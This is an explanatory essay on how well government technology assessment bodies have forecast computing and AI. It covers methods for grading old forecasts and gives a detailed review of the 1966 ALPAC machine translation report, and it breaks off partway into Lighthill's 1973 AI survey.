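# How well government technology assessment bodies have forecast computing and AI

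## Who assesses technology for governments, and what they forecast

Technology assessment is research into how a technology is likely to develop and what effects its use will have, done for people who make public decisions about it. Governments and parliaments have paid for such research since the 1960s. They get it from offices attached to legislatures, committees of national academies, state research institutes and commissions that exist for a year or two. Computing has been one of the subjects from the start, and artificial intelligence (AI) for nearly as long. These bodies have therefore published expert forecasts about computing for some sixty years, and many are now old enough to check.

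### Early warning, and a second motive

In October 1966 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, led by the Connecticut Democrat Emilio Daddario, published a report on the side effects of technical innovation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009), the report was the first to use the term "technology assessment". It listed dangers including pesticides, pollution, radioactive waste, unemployment caused by technology, and the invasion of privacy by computer data banks. The subcommittee wanted Congress to have an "early warning" system for both the good and bad results of innovation.

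Later definitions continued to emphasize unplanned effects. Joseph Coates's 1976 definition, the first formal one according to the International Association for Impact Assessment's page *Technology Assessment*, covers "unintended, indirect, or delayed" consequences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, still includes indirect and delayed effects in the definition in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). Just after Congress voted for an assessment office in 1972, *The Genie in the Bottle*, in the periodical *Resources*, pointed out that even the intended results of a new technology are hard to predict, and the second- and third-round consequences harder still.

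Congress had another, probably stronger, reason for wanting the office, which was to get technical advice independent of the executive branch. By the early 1960s the President had science advisers and agencies full of engineers, while members of Congress voted on moon rockets and missile defences with almost no technical help. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees often relied for expert advice on the scientists who would spend the money. The historian Gregory Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, argues that this wish for independent advice did more to create the US Office of Technology Assessment than worry about the environment did. Congress therefore kept tight control of the office, which came to answer requests more than it looked ahead.

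Peter Blair's *Technology Assessment* (1994), written while he was one of the office's assistant directors, similarly describes a mandate that had drifted from identifying "early indications" of technology's effects to analysing whatever policy problem a committee had in front of it. The office's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to return it to foresight by drawing up a list of priorities. In an interview with Statecraft, *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Blair recalled that the committee chairs on the governing board saw the list as competition for studies they wanted done immediately.

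An office that takes its questions from committees doesn't choose which technologies to watch. When it missed a development, its analysts may have failed to see it coming, or no committee may have asked about it.

### The bodies

Some technology assessment offices work for legislatures. The model is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, after it had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Congress already had two advisers, but as OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* explains, one mainly evaluated existing programmes and the other supplied quick information on bills. GAO has produced technology assessments since 2002. European parliaments began to set up their own units in the 1980s, and Germany's dates from 1990, according to the United Nations' *Technology foresight and technology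 assessment for sustainable development* (2025).

A national academy is a society of eminent scientists that also gives advice. The US National Academies, which include the National Research Council, have an 1863 charter that requires them to investigate any scientific question a government department asks. More than 6,000 volunteers serve on their committees each year, and each committee has to reach a consensus. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service report, cites 2006 testimony from Blair, who had by then moved to the academies. He said an average study took 18 months, often after six to nine months of contracting. In computing, a report that takes this long can be out of date when it is published, even apart from its forecasts.

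Government foresight institutes look further ahead. Foresight is organised government work on possible futures, which may or may not include a prediction. The United Nations puts the horizon, the time between a forecast and the date it is about, at three to five years for a typical assessment of a particular technology and at decades for foresight. Japan has run large foresight surveys roughly every five years since 1971, and its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy has run them since the fifth, in 1992. Their main tool is the Delphi survey, which polls experts in two or more rounds and shows them the group's earlier answers before they answer again. The Government of Japan's *Contribution by Japan* (2024) gives the surveys' purposes as insight into the future that science and technology will bring about and evidence for policy.

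Governments also set up temporary commissions or staffs for a single job and then dissolve them. An early example is the National Goals Research Staff, which President Nixon created in 1969 with "forecasting future developments" among its duties. It published its only report in July 1970. Such bodies can be quick and well connected, but they no longer exist by the time anyone could ask them how their forecasts turned out.

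### Four kinds of statement

The reports mix very different kinds of sentences, whoever writes them. The examples below are invented. Suppose they come from a study of machines that take dictation, published by an office in 1985.

| Kind of statement | Example | Can a later reader score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the present | "Machines now on sale recognise a thousand words, with a pause after each." | Yes, against the records of 1985, though this tests knowledge and not foresight. |
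| Forecast of capability | "By 1995 a desktop machine will take down ordinary speech from any speaker." | Yes, provided it has a date and a standard of performance. |
| Forecast of social effect | "By 2000 half of all typists will have lost their jobs to such machines." | In part. Statistics count typists, but they don't show why the jobs went. |
| Policy option | "Congress could pay to retrain typists." | No. It makes no claim about what will happen. |

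GAO sorts the questions in its assessments into three groups: the status of a technology and the obstacles to developing it, the opportunities and challenges of using it, and the policy implications or options. None of the three directly covers what the technology will be able to do by a given year. Capability forecasts tend to appear indirectly, as remarks about what is "near" in a chapter on the state of the art or as unstated assumptions behind a policy option, so graders have to search for them.

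In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, the German philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald works out which statements events can contradict. Some consequences follow from a machine's design and can be tested in a laboratory. A claim that a technology will achieve its purpose can also be proved wrong, since the machine may not work. Claims about demand and public acceptance are harder to test, because people read forecasts and act on them. If Congress reads the sentence about typists and pays to retrain them, the retraining may make the forecast false. When an assessment compares several courses of action, nobody can observe the results of the ones the government turns down. A policy option usually carries a conditional forecast ("if Congress does this, that will follow"), which can be checked only if Congress adopts the option.

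Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told Daddario's subcommittee in 1970 that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible". He argued that societies are so complex that no committee could work out a technology's effects, even past ones, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee and leave the rest to the market. His argument is about social effects and applies much less to forecasts of what a machine will do. If he was right, official forecasts should be clearly worse on jobs and privacy than on hardware and software, and we can check the record to see whether they are.

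### Was prediction ever the job?

Defenders of these bodies answer criticism of their forecasts by saying that forecasting was never the main task. A 1967 statement by Daddario supports them. He wrote that assessment "is not technological forecasting or program planning", and described it as a balanced analysis of how a programme could proceed, with the benefits and risks of each alternative. The Office of Technology Assessment took a similar approach. Blair recalled that it stopped making recommendations after its first study and instead set out the likely consequences of different options.

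British officials take a similar view of foresight. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (October 2025 version) tells civil servants that there is "no one version of the future". Ruth Marshall, who leads the office's work on futures skills, told the University of Bath that the aim is to explore uncertainty and build resilience "rather than predicting what will happen". Foresight work usually produces a set of scenarios, each describing one possible future, generally without a probability. Events can hardly prove such a set wrong, and a critic can say at most that it omitted what happened.

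The defence is partly fair, but not all the founders agreed with it. Daddario himself later wrote that assessment "incorporates prediction and planning", and he wanted it to concentrate on consequences that analysts could predict with a useful degree of probability. Nixon's staff described it in 1970 as "a systematic planning or forecasting process". In 1971, Congress's research service wanted assessors to foresee catastrophic consequences before a technology became entrenched.

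Grunwald argues that no one can know whether a forecast is correct until the time it covers has passed, and decisions have to be made before then. He adds that assessors can't say in advance how reliable a forecast is, because that estimate would be another forecast, whose reliability would also have to be estimated, and so on without end. He concludes that assessors should stop promising accuracy and instead offer good reasons that everyone can criticize.

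The regress seems less serious once forecasters have a track record. We can see that one weather service has been right more often than another without having a theory of tomorrow's weather. Grunwald would presumably reply that weather repeats itself and technologies don't, and that people learn, so past success may not carry over. This is a real difficulty, and a reason to be cautious about drawing lessons from a few dozen official reports. But he also writes that an empirical study would presumably find reasoned predictions more accurate, in most cases, than unreasoned ones, which implies that accuracy can be studied.

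Forecasts also matter in practice, because a legislature choosing between options relies on some picture of what computers will be able to do. If that picture is badly wrong, careful analysis of the options won't make up for it. It therefore seems reasonable to judge these bodies by the forecasts they explicitly made, and to note the large developments they left out, without counting every scenario that didn't happen as a failed forecast.

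### What "AI" meant at different times

Officials writing about AI in different decades were describing different technologies. The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For most of the next thirty years, AI programmers mainly wrote rules that spelled out how to prove a theorem, parse a sentence or choose a chess move. These programs did well on small, tidy problems but broke down on larger ones, and in the 1970s funders in the United States and Britain cut their support sharply.

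Funding for AI returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and suggest antibiotics. Companies bought expert systems for tasks like checking computer orders, and in 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers suited to logical reasoning. The boom was over by the end of the decade. The rules were expensive to write and maintain, and the programs failed on problems just outside their subject. Researchers call this slump and the earlier one "AI winters".

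Neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting many numerical weights, had existed throughout this period but were often out of favour. That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered one in ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. It made errors on about 15 per cent of the images, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design well suited to learning from huge amounts of text. Laboratories then trained larger and larger transformers to predict the next word, which led to the language models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. More recent models also work through long chains of reasoning and operate computers by themselves.

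A 1985 report that discusses only expert systems missed the method that later became dominant, but its forecast of what computers would eventually do could still have been right.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Any forecast of machine capability that has come due must be checked against what language models can now do. They converse, translate and write software, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes the figure in its title from a securities filing by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

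The models also do original mathematics and science. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version that a computer can check step by step. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day, and it got 49 right.

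The same systems still get some questions wrong that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collects 544 such questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

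Forecasts of social effects are harder to settle, even now. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 per cent. He calls the signs that AI has made the economy more productive "debatable and not large".

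## How an old forecast is scored

Published success rates for technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead range from 14 to 89 per cent. Some forecasters are better than others, but much of the gap comes from differences in grading. Graders have to decide which sentences to score, what would make each one true, when to check, whom to ask, and how to count the answers.

### Turning a report into a list

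A grader first extracts the forecasts from the text. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins's team at Bryce Space and Technology, a US consultancy, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. The team used a lexicon so that everyone would read vague words the same way. "Soon" meant one to five years, and "significant" growth meant more than 15 per cent. The team treated "will", "likely" and "probably" as definite predictions, and did not count sentences with "may", "could" or "perhaps" as forecasts.

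For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rewrote statements that a technology might arrive if research went well as statements that it would arrive.

Both rules handle hedged forecasts poorly. If a parliamentary office writes that machines "may" take dictation within ten years, the first rule discards the sentence and the second treats it as a confident prediction. This probably affects official bodies more than most forecasters. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than those from other sources.

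### What counts as true, and on what date

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how widespread the technology had to become. Mullins gives the example of flying cars, which existed by 2010 but were not commonplace. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist. They counted a statement as true if someone in the developed world had built a complete system that passed its tests, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. They reasoned that armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, so sales are a poor measure of the technology. That makes sense for weapons, but less for office computers, where the forecaster usually cares about how many people will use them.

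Timing is harder to score. Mullins counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti, by contrast, accepted anything that existed by 2020. If an analyst in 1996 had forecast a new sensor for 2020 and armies had it by 2005, Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast true. Under the 30 per cent rule it would be a failure, because the sensor arrived before the window opened in about 2013.

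A forecast's score also depends on the grading date, when someone judges whether it came true. Kott and Perconti published in July 2018, so some forecasts their graders marked false still had two years to come true. Grading later can also reverse a verdict. A grader in 2010 would have marked true the claim that no computer will ever translate a newspaper article well, but a grader in 2026 has to mark it false.

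The last choice before counting is who judges the forecasts. The Army study used ten senior civilian scientists from the Army, each with a doctorate and at least 20 years' experience. Between four and ten of them graded each statement. Where they disagreed, the study used the prevailing view, with extra weight for whoever knew the field best, rather than an average. Mullins's team instead looked for published evidence, from two independent sources if possible, and a senior analyst checked the result. An outsider can repeat this method more easily, but the team could settle only 435 of the 761 forecasts it considered specific enough to check. It dropped the rest for lack of time or evidence, so its success rates describe forecasts whose outcomes were easy to look up.

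### Ten forecasts, counted several ways

Suppose that in 2000 an assessment office listed ten tasks and gave a probability that computers would do each one in every hospital by 2010. The office, its forecasts and the outcomes are all invented.

| Task | Probability given | State in 2010 | Year fully true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store patients' records | 90% | True | 2004 |
| Book appointments | 90% | True | 2003 |
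| Send prescriptions to pharmacies | 90% | True | 2008 |
| Plan the use of operating theatres | 70% | True | 2009 |
| Take doctors' dictation | 80% | Partly true | 2012 |
| Monitor patients at home | 70% | Partly true | 2013 |
| Translate for foreign patients | 60% | Partly true | 2017 |
| Find fractures on X-rays | 70% | False | 2018 |
| Deliver meals by robot | 60% | False | Not by 2026 |
| Diagnose patients without a doctor | 60% | False | Not by 2026 |

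Here is how the office does under the usual measures.

| Measure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict count | Only fully true forecasts score | 40% |
| Half credit | A partly true forecast scores one half | 55% |
| Lenient count | Partly true scores the same as fully true | 70% |
| Strict count, graded late | Fully true by 2026 | 80% |
| Timing window | Fully true between 2007 and 2013 | 40% |
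| Signed timing error | Average of actual year minus predicted year | 0.5 years late |
| Absolute timing error | The same, ignoring early or late | 4.5 years |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between probability and outcome | 0.28 |

So the same forecasts can have a success rate of anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, depending on how they are scored. The lenient count resembles the "realization rate" in Japan's foresight surveys, which includes partly realized forecasts. The strict count and the timing window both give 40 per cent, but they have only two successes in common. The window excludes records and appointments, which came too early, and includes dictation and home monitoring, which came a little late.

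The two timing errors differ because early and late arrivals cancel out in the signed version, so an office can be years off on nearly every forecast and still look unbiased. Both figures exclude the meal robots and the automatic diagnosis, which haven't happened and so have no arrival date to compare with the forecast. A forecaster whose worst predictions never come true can therefore have a small timing error.

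The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. With strict grading, our office scores 0.28, slightly worse than always answering "50 per cent". It was overconfident, since its average probability was 74 per cent and only 40 per cent of its forecasts came true. With lenient grading, it scores 0.16 and looks quite good. The score therefore still depends on what the grader counts as true, even when forecasts include probabilities.

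Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, applied Brier scores to a foundation's own forecasts about its grants. Graders can seldom do this with older technology forecasts because few of them include numerical probabilities.

### What the large studies found

The US Department of Defense hired the Tauri Group, the consultancy from which Bryce later emerged, to find out which forecasting methods to trust. The first study checked 310 forecasts. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, the method and the horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. In Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. The group then extended the work to 300 documents from universities,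 companies and governments and verified 1,055 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons were again more accurate.

Mullins later applied the same 30 per cent rule only to long-range forecasts, which covered subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, those based on computer models 38 per cent, scenarios 30 per cent and expert opinion 16 per cent.

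This ranking of methods partly reflects differences between the documents the forecasts came from. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Its experts tried to predict when things like general immunization against bacteria and viruses would arrive. The trend forecasts came from two sets of United Nations projections, on city populations and farming, and a NASA study of space technology. Some of these topics are much easier to forecast than others. With so few documents, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effects of the topic and the forecasters.

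Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts are best at predicting *if* something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. In the later sample, however, 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true, regardless of date, compared with 52 of 78 trend forecasts, so the experts did worse on "if" as well. The RAND study dominates this comparison too, so the result doesn't prove the reverse, but it casts doubt on the original conclusion.

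Mullins found similar success rates for forecasts looking ten years ahead (34 per cent), 11 to 20 years ahead (33 per cent) and more than 20 years ahead (36 per cent). But the 30 per cent window grows with the horizon, so a ten-year forecast has seven calendar years in which to come true and a thirty-year forecast has nineteen. The longer forecasts had more room to be right by luck and still did only about as well, which suggests that they were less accurate.

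The Army study has the highest scores. Kott and Perconti report an average grade of 0.76 out of 1, with partial credit. The share of statements counted as correct is 81 per cent if a score of one half is enough, and 73 per cent if the score must be higher. The range is narrower than in the hospital example because the graders gave 71 of the 81 statements either full marks or none.

The 89 per cent figure is the share of statements that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still attracting money. That test is too generous to measure accuracy. A 1970 forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 would pass, since laboratories have made progress and are still trying. The test instead measures whether a forecast was useful to a research manager. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly argues that a forecast can succeed without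 being accurate. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) puts the result at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

In their results, statements about information technologies (sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems) averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about physical technologies (weapons, armour and vehicles). The difference is statistically significant whether a grade of exactly one half counts as a success (*p* = 0.004) or not (*p* = 0.035). Statements about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about line-of-sight weapons lowest, at 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, as did Richard Albright when he regraded a set of 1967 forecasts for the year 2000.

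Albright's explanation is that computing steadily became cheaper and more powerful, so forecasters could extend the trends. The scoring probably helps too. If any technology that exists by 2020 counts as a success, a forecaster who underestimates the speed of progress still gets full marks. This can't fully explain the result, since the Tauri Group's timing window does penalize forecasts when the technology arrives early. Most of the 38 information statements are about sensors, jammers, networks and displays, and few are about a machine exercising judgement, so the result is weak evidence that anyone could forecast AI.

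### How much of this is about governments

These studies tell us less about official forecasters than their size suggests.

| Study | Official forecasts in the sample | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Some, mixed with other sources | Event within 30% of the horizon |
| Kott and Perconti | One source of five, a US Army project | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit |
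| Mullins | 10 of 16 documents | Event within 30% of the horizon |

The other four sources in the Army study are a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a Brookings Institution scholar and a thriller. The thriller is not a government forecast, even though its author was an Army intelligence officer.

Mullins has the most material from official bodies, though much of it comes from the United Nations and other international organisations, and under a third of the verified forecasts concern technology. None of the 16 documents is a report from a parliamentary technology office. Adding up the counts for each document gives success rates of 36 per cent (113 of 310) for governmental and intergovernmental bodies and 32 per cent (39 of 121) for everyone else. Fye and colleagues also found similar success rates for government documents and other sources. So official forecasters don't seem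 to be notably better or worse than others, at least on statements clear enough to check.

### What a success rate leaves out

A grader who knows what happened can easily read a vague forecast in the way that fits the outcome. The 1964 RAND experts predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which makes a reader today think of the internet. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out that the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Hindsight can also work against the forecaster. The same experts predicted a light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers by 1984. Mullins's researchers noticed that the bazooka had been around since 1942, and reasonably suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

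Strict rules do not solve the problem, because they also produce strange verdicts. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the 2018 study, reviewed the results and found a 1975 forecast describing the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The graders marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. Another forecast said that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 per cent, which most people would call close, but the forecast failed because the share had passed 55 per cent in 1985, just outside the window. The foundation advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

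Easy forecasts inflate the score. One of the 81 statements in the Army study is that computers will be widely used on the battlefield, which was a safe prediction around 1999. It counts as much as a statement about laser weapons, and it helps raise the average for the information group.

The obvious remedy is to compare the forecasts with a naive one that took no effort to make. If most of the imaginary hospitals already used computers for records, appointments and prescriptions in 2000, a clerk could have predicted that only those three of the ten uses would become universal by 2010. The clerk would have been right nine times out of ten on the strict count, compared with four for the office. The RAND Forecasting Initiative compared a crowd's forecasts with a simple projection of past figures on 16 questions with numerical answers. For most old government reports, nobody recorded a naive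 forecast at the time, and a grader who invents one now already knows the answers.

Mullins used random guessing as a substitute. A guess spread evenly over 59 years would land in the window 21 per cent of the time on average. That figure depends heavily on the window, falling below 2 per cent if the guess has to hit the exact year and rising to 60 per cent if the error can be as long as the forecast horizon. The study concludes that every method beat guessing, but its test could only show that a method was *worse* than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better. Expert opinion scored 17 per cent in the sample used for the test, below the 21 per cent expected from guessing. Open Philanthropy also found the random baseline unconvincing, partly because many of the forecasts weren't about the date of an event.

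The most serious gap in these measures is that they ignore omissions, the important developments within a forecast's own subject that it didn't mention. Every measure above starts from a list of what the forecasters wrote, so an omission can't lower their score. If patients in the imaginary country had begun to look up their symptoms online before seeing a doctor, and this had changed hospitals more than all ten predicted uses together, the office would still score 40 or 80 per cent. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count omissions, and write that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one.

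To count omissions properly, a grader would list the main developments in the field before opening the old report, then check which of them appear in it. The list would depend on which developments the grader considers important. It would also have to fit the report's scope, since a study of hospital software should not be marked down for leaving out new vaccines. The grader would also need a rule for developments that the report's authors mentioned but dismissed, which are errors of judgement rather than omissions and which readers could have disputed at the time.

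## Committees asked whether to keep funding a field: machine translation in 1966 and British AI in 1973

The two best-known official reviews of early language processing and AI were commissioned to help funding bodies decide whether to keep paying for a field of research. The reviewers judged each field mostly by how well its machines worked at the time. Forecasting how well machines will work in twenty years also requires some idea of how fast they are improving, which neither review measured. Although neither was commissioned as a forecast, many readers took both as predictions of failure.

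### What the American agencies wanted to know

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice, and its National Research Council set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chair. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (who resigned in December 1964), the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. According to *ALPAC*, a retrospective review of the committee's report (Hutchins 1996), both had become disillusioned with the field.

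Agencies could justify machine translation research as good science or as a way to get better or cheaper translation soon. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical benefit, and it judged the work on that basis. It considered only the needs of American officials and scientists, who mainly needed Russian translated into English.

The 1966 committee found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that anyone would pay heavily to mechanise a trade with fewer than 5,000 workers.

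The committee did find one sign of unmet demand. Some agencies could get free translations through a programme funded with surplus foreign currency, and demand was five times what it could supply. The committee did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, arguing that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable".

### How good the machines were

The committee defined machine translation as turning a source text into useful English without a human translator or editor. It printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and two others had "onion/bow" in a list of seeds because the Russian word can mean either.

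Carroll tested quality more carefully. He took six English translations of a Russian book called *Machine and Thought*, three by people and three by computers, and drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who could read scientific Russian rated the translated sentences on nine-point scales. No rater saw two translations of the same sentence or knew which translations came from a machine.

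On the intelligibility scale, 9 meant perfectly clear and 1 meant hopeless. Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. Raters read a translated sentence, then the original, and judged how much the original added, which indicated how much the translation had lost. The students saw a careful English version instead of the original.

The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that the general idea was intelligible "only after considerable study". All three human translations also rated better for fidelity than the machine translations. However, some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones. Carroll suggested using his scale to track improvements in machine translation.

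His experiment measured the machines of the mid-1960s well, but a single measurement can't show a trend. The committee's only comparison over time was with a demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM in January 1954. The 1954 output was easier to read than that of the newer systems, which made ten years of work look like a decline. But the 1954 program had handled a small set of specially chosen sentences, such as one about the price of crude oil, while the newer systems had to translate whatever the article contained. Hutchins calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method, and points out that two of the four newer systems were still prototypes.

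### The cost argument

Bad translations can still be worth having if they are cheap enough, so the committee worked out when unedited machine output would save money. In slightly simplified notation, the saving *S* on 1,000 Russian words is

*S* = *H* − *M* − *W* × *N* × *D*

where *H* is the cost of a human translation, *M* the cost of the machine's, *W* the hourly cost of a reader's time, *N* the number of readers, and *D* the extra hours each of them needs to read the machine's version. ALPAC put *H* at $21.60, *M* at $7.63, *W* at $10 and *D* at 0.08, which gives *S* = 13.97 − 0.80*N*. The machine saves money with up to 17 readers and loses it with 18 or more. One agency distributed most of its translations in 175 copies. If every copy had a reader, the machine would lose about $126 per 1,000 words.

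The value of *D* comes from Carroll's raters, who took about twice as long to read machine output. The committee also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research, in which readers were only 21 per cent slower, although their comprehension was 25 to 29 per cent lower. Using the 21 per cent figure would move the break-even point from 17 readers to 83, but machine translation would still be the worse choice for a document with 175 readers.

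The equation also implies that human translation would have been cheaper for any document with more than 27 readers, even if the machine's work had cost nothing. If the machine's English had been as easy to read as a person's, machine translation would have been cheaper regardless of the number of readers. Its long-term prospects therefore depended on how fast its quality would improve, and the committee had no useful data on this.

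Agencies could also pay people to correct the output. The committee sent 23 translators one passage to translate and a machine translation of another to correct. Eight found correcting harder than translating, six found it about the same, eight found it easier and one was in between. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, but the four fastest translators would have lost 34 per cent of their output by switching to correction, while the four slowest would have gained 37 per cent. Hutchins objects that the trial was inconclusive and that the committee emphasised the negative side in its main text. There it quoted at length a translator who had found correcting at least as slow as translating.

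### "No immediate or predictable prospect"

In 1966 the committee concluded that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The claim about the immediate future is easy to grade, but no "predictable" prospect could mean that success was a long way off, or only that nobody could say when it would come.

Other passages support the weaker reading. The members thought a sudden success "very unlikely" but admitted that no one could rule it out. They quoted Victor Yngve, a machine translation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the necessary knowledge. The members even favoured continuing the work "in the name of science", as long as nobody justified it by promising better practical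 translation.

The committee's first recommendation was to fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. The academy's reviewers still feared that agencies would use the report to justify cutting this work too, so they asked Pierce for a separate statement, which accompanied the report. He recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. This was more than the field's previous average of about $2 million a year, based on the committee's estimate that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years.

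He wrote that small experiments and "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive", and that researchers would meet the real problems only above a certain size of grammar, dictionary and corpus (a collection of texts). Hutchins presents this statement as making up for recommendations that supported no kind of language processing, but his list of those recommendations omits the one on computational linguistics.

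Pierce's remark about scale has held up better than anything else in the document. From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM showed that a program could learn to translate from statistics on a huge collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in both English and French. Google's researchers first tested the transformer mainly on translation. Pierce deserves only partial credit, because he wanted large collections so that linguists could test their theories, whereas the programs learned from the texts with very little linguistic theory.

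### Was ALPAC right?

The committee was right about the near term. In the 1970s machine translation was useful in niches. The US Air Force adopted a newer program, SYSTRAN, in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and stock phrases. But no system could turn general scientific prose into English that people could read comfortably without an editor. Hutchins, a critic of the report, accepts that the quality of machine translation was poor and didn't appear to justify the money. He also thinks the committee was right to recommend more basic research and better computer aids for human translators.

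In 2026, sixty years after ALPAC's report, a language model can now turn a Russian research paper into fluent English in minutes with no editor, which meets ALPAC's own definition of machine translation. Most of its sentences would probably score 8 or 9 on Carroll's scale. People still check translations of contracts and treaties, and the models do worse in languages with little written text to learn from. Many professional translators now make their living correcting machine output, work that most of the committee's volunteers found tedious.

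The committee was right under either of two readings of "predictable". Its members may have meant that nobody could put a date on success, or that success was too far off to plan for. The second reading holds for any normal planning period, since good general translation took about fifty years to arrive. Those who concluded that machine translation was hopeless were wrong, but the committee never wrote that.

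The committee's worst misjudgement was about demand. It counted existing translators and readers and concluded that the market was small. Much of what machines translate today is web pages, messages and product reviews that nobody would have paid a person to translate. The committee had seen a hint of this in the excess demand for free translations but disregarded it. Hutchins similarly faults the members for looking only at American agencies and ignoring the needs of business in an already expanding world economy.

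### Lighthill's survey of AI

The American findings soon became evidence in a British review of AI. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that Edinburgh was becoming the centre of British AI research in the 1960s, with a department directed from 1966 by Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outside opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics.

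Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it with replies from four scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973). He described the survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a study based on Lighthill's papers, found that he had charged for 39 days' work. Agar also argues that the council had given him a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it looked. In about 1990, a contributor to *Comments on Martin Lam's article* defended the choice of Lighthill as normal British practice.

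Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** This was work with a practical purpose, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech or working out chemical structures.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system.** Here researchers used programs to test theories in psychology and brain science.
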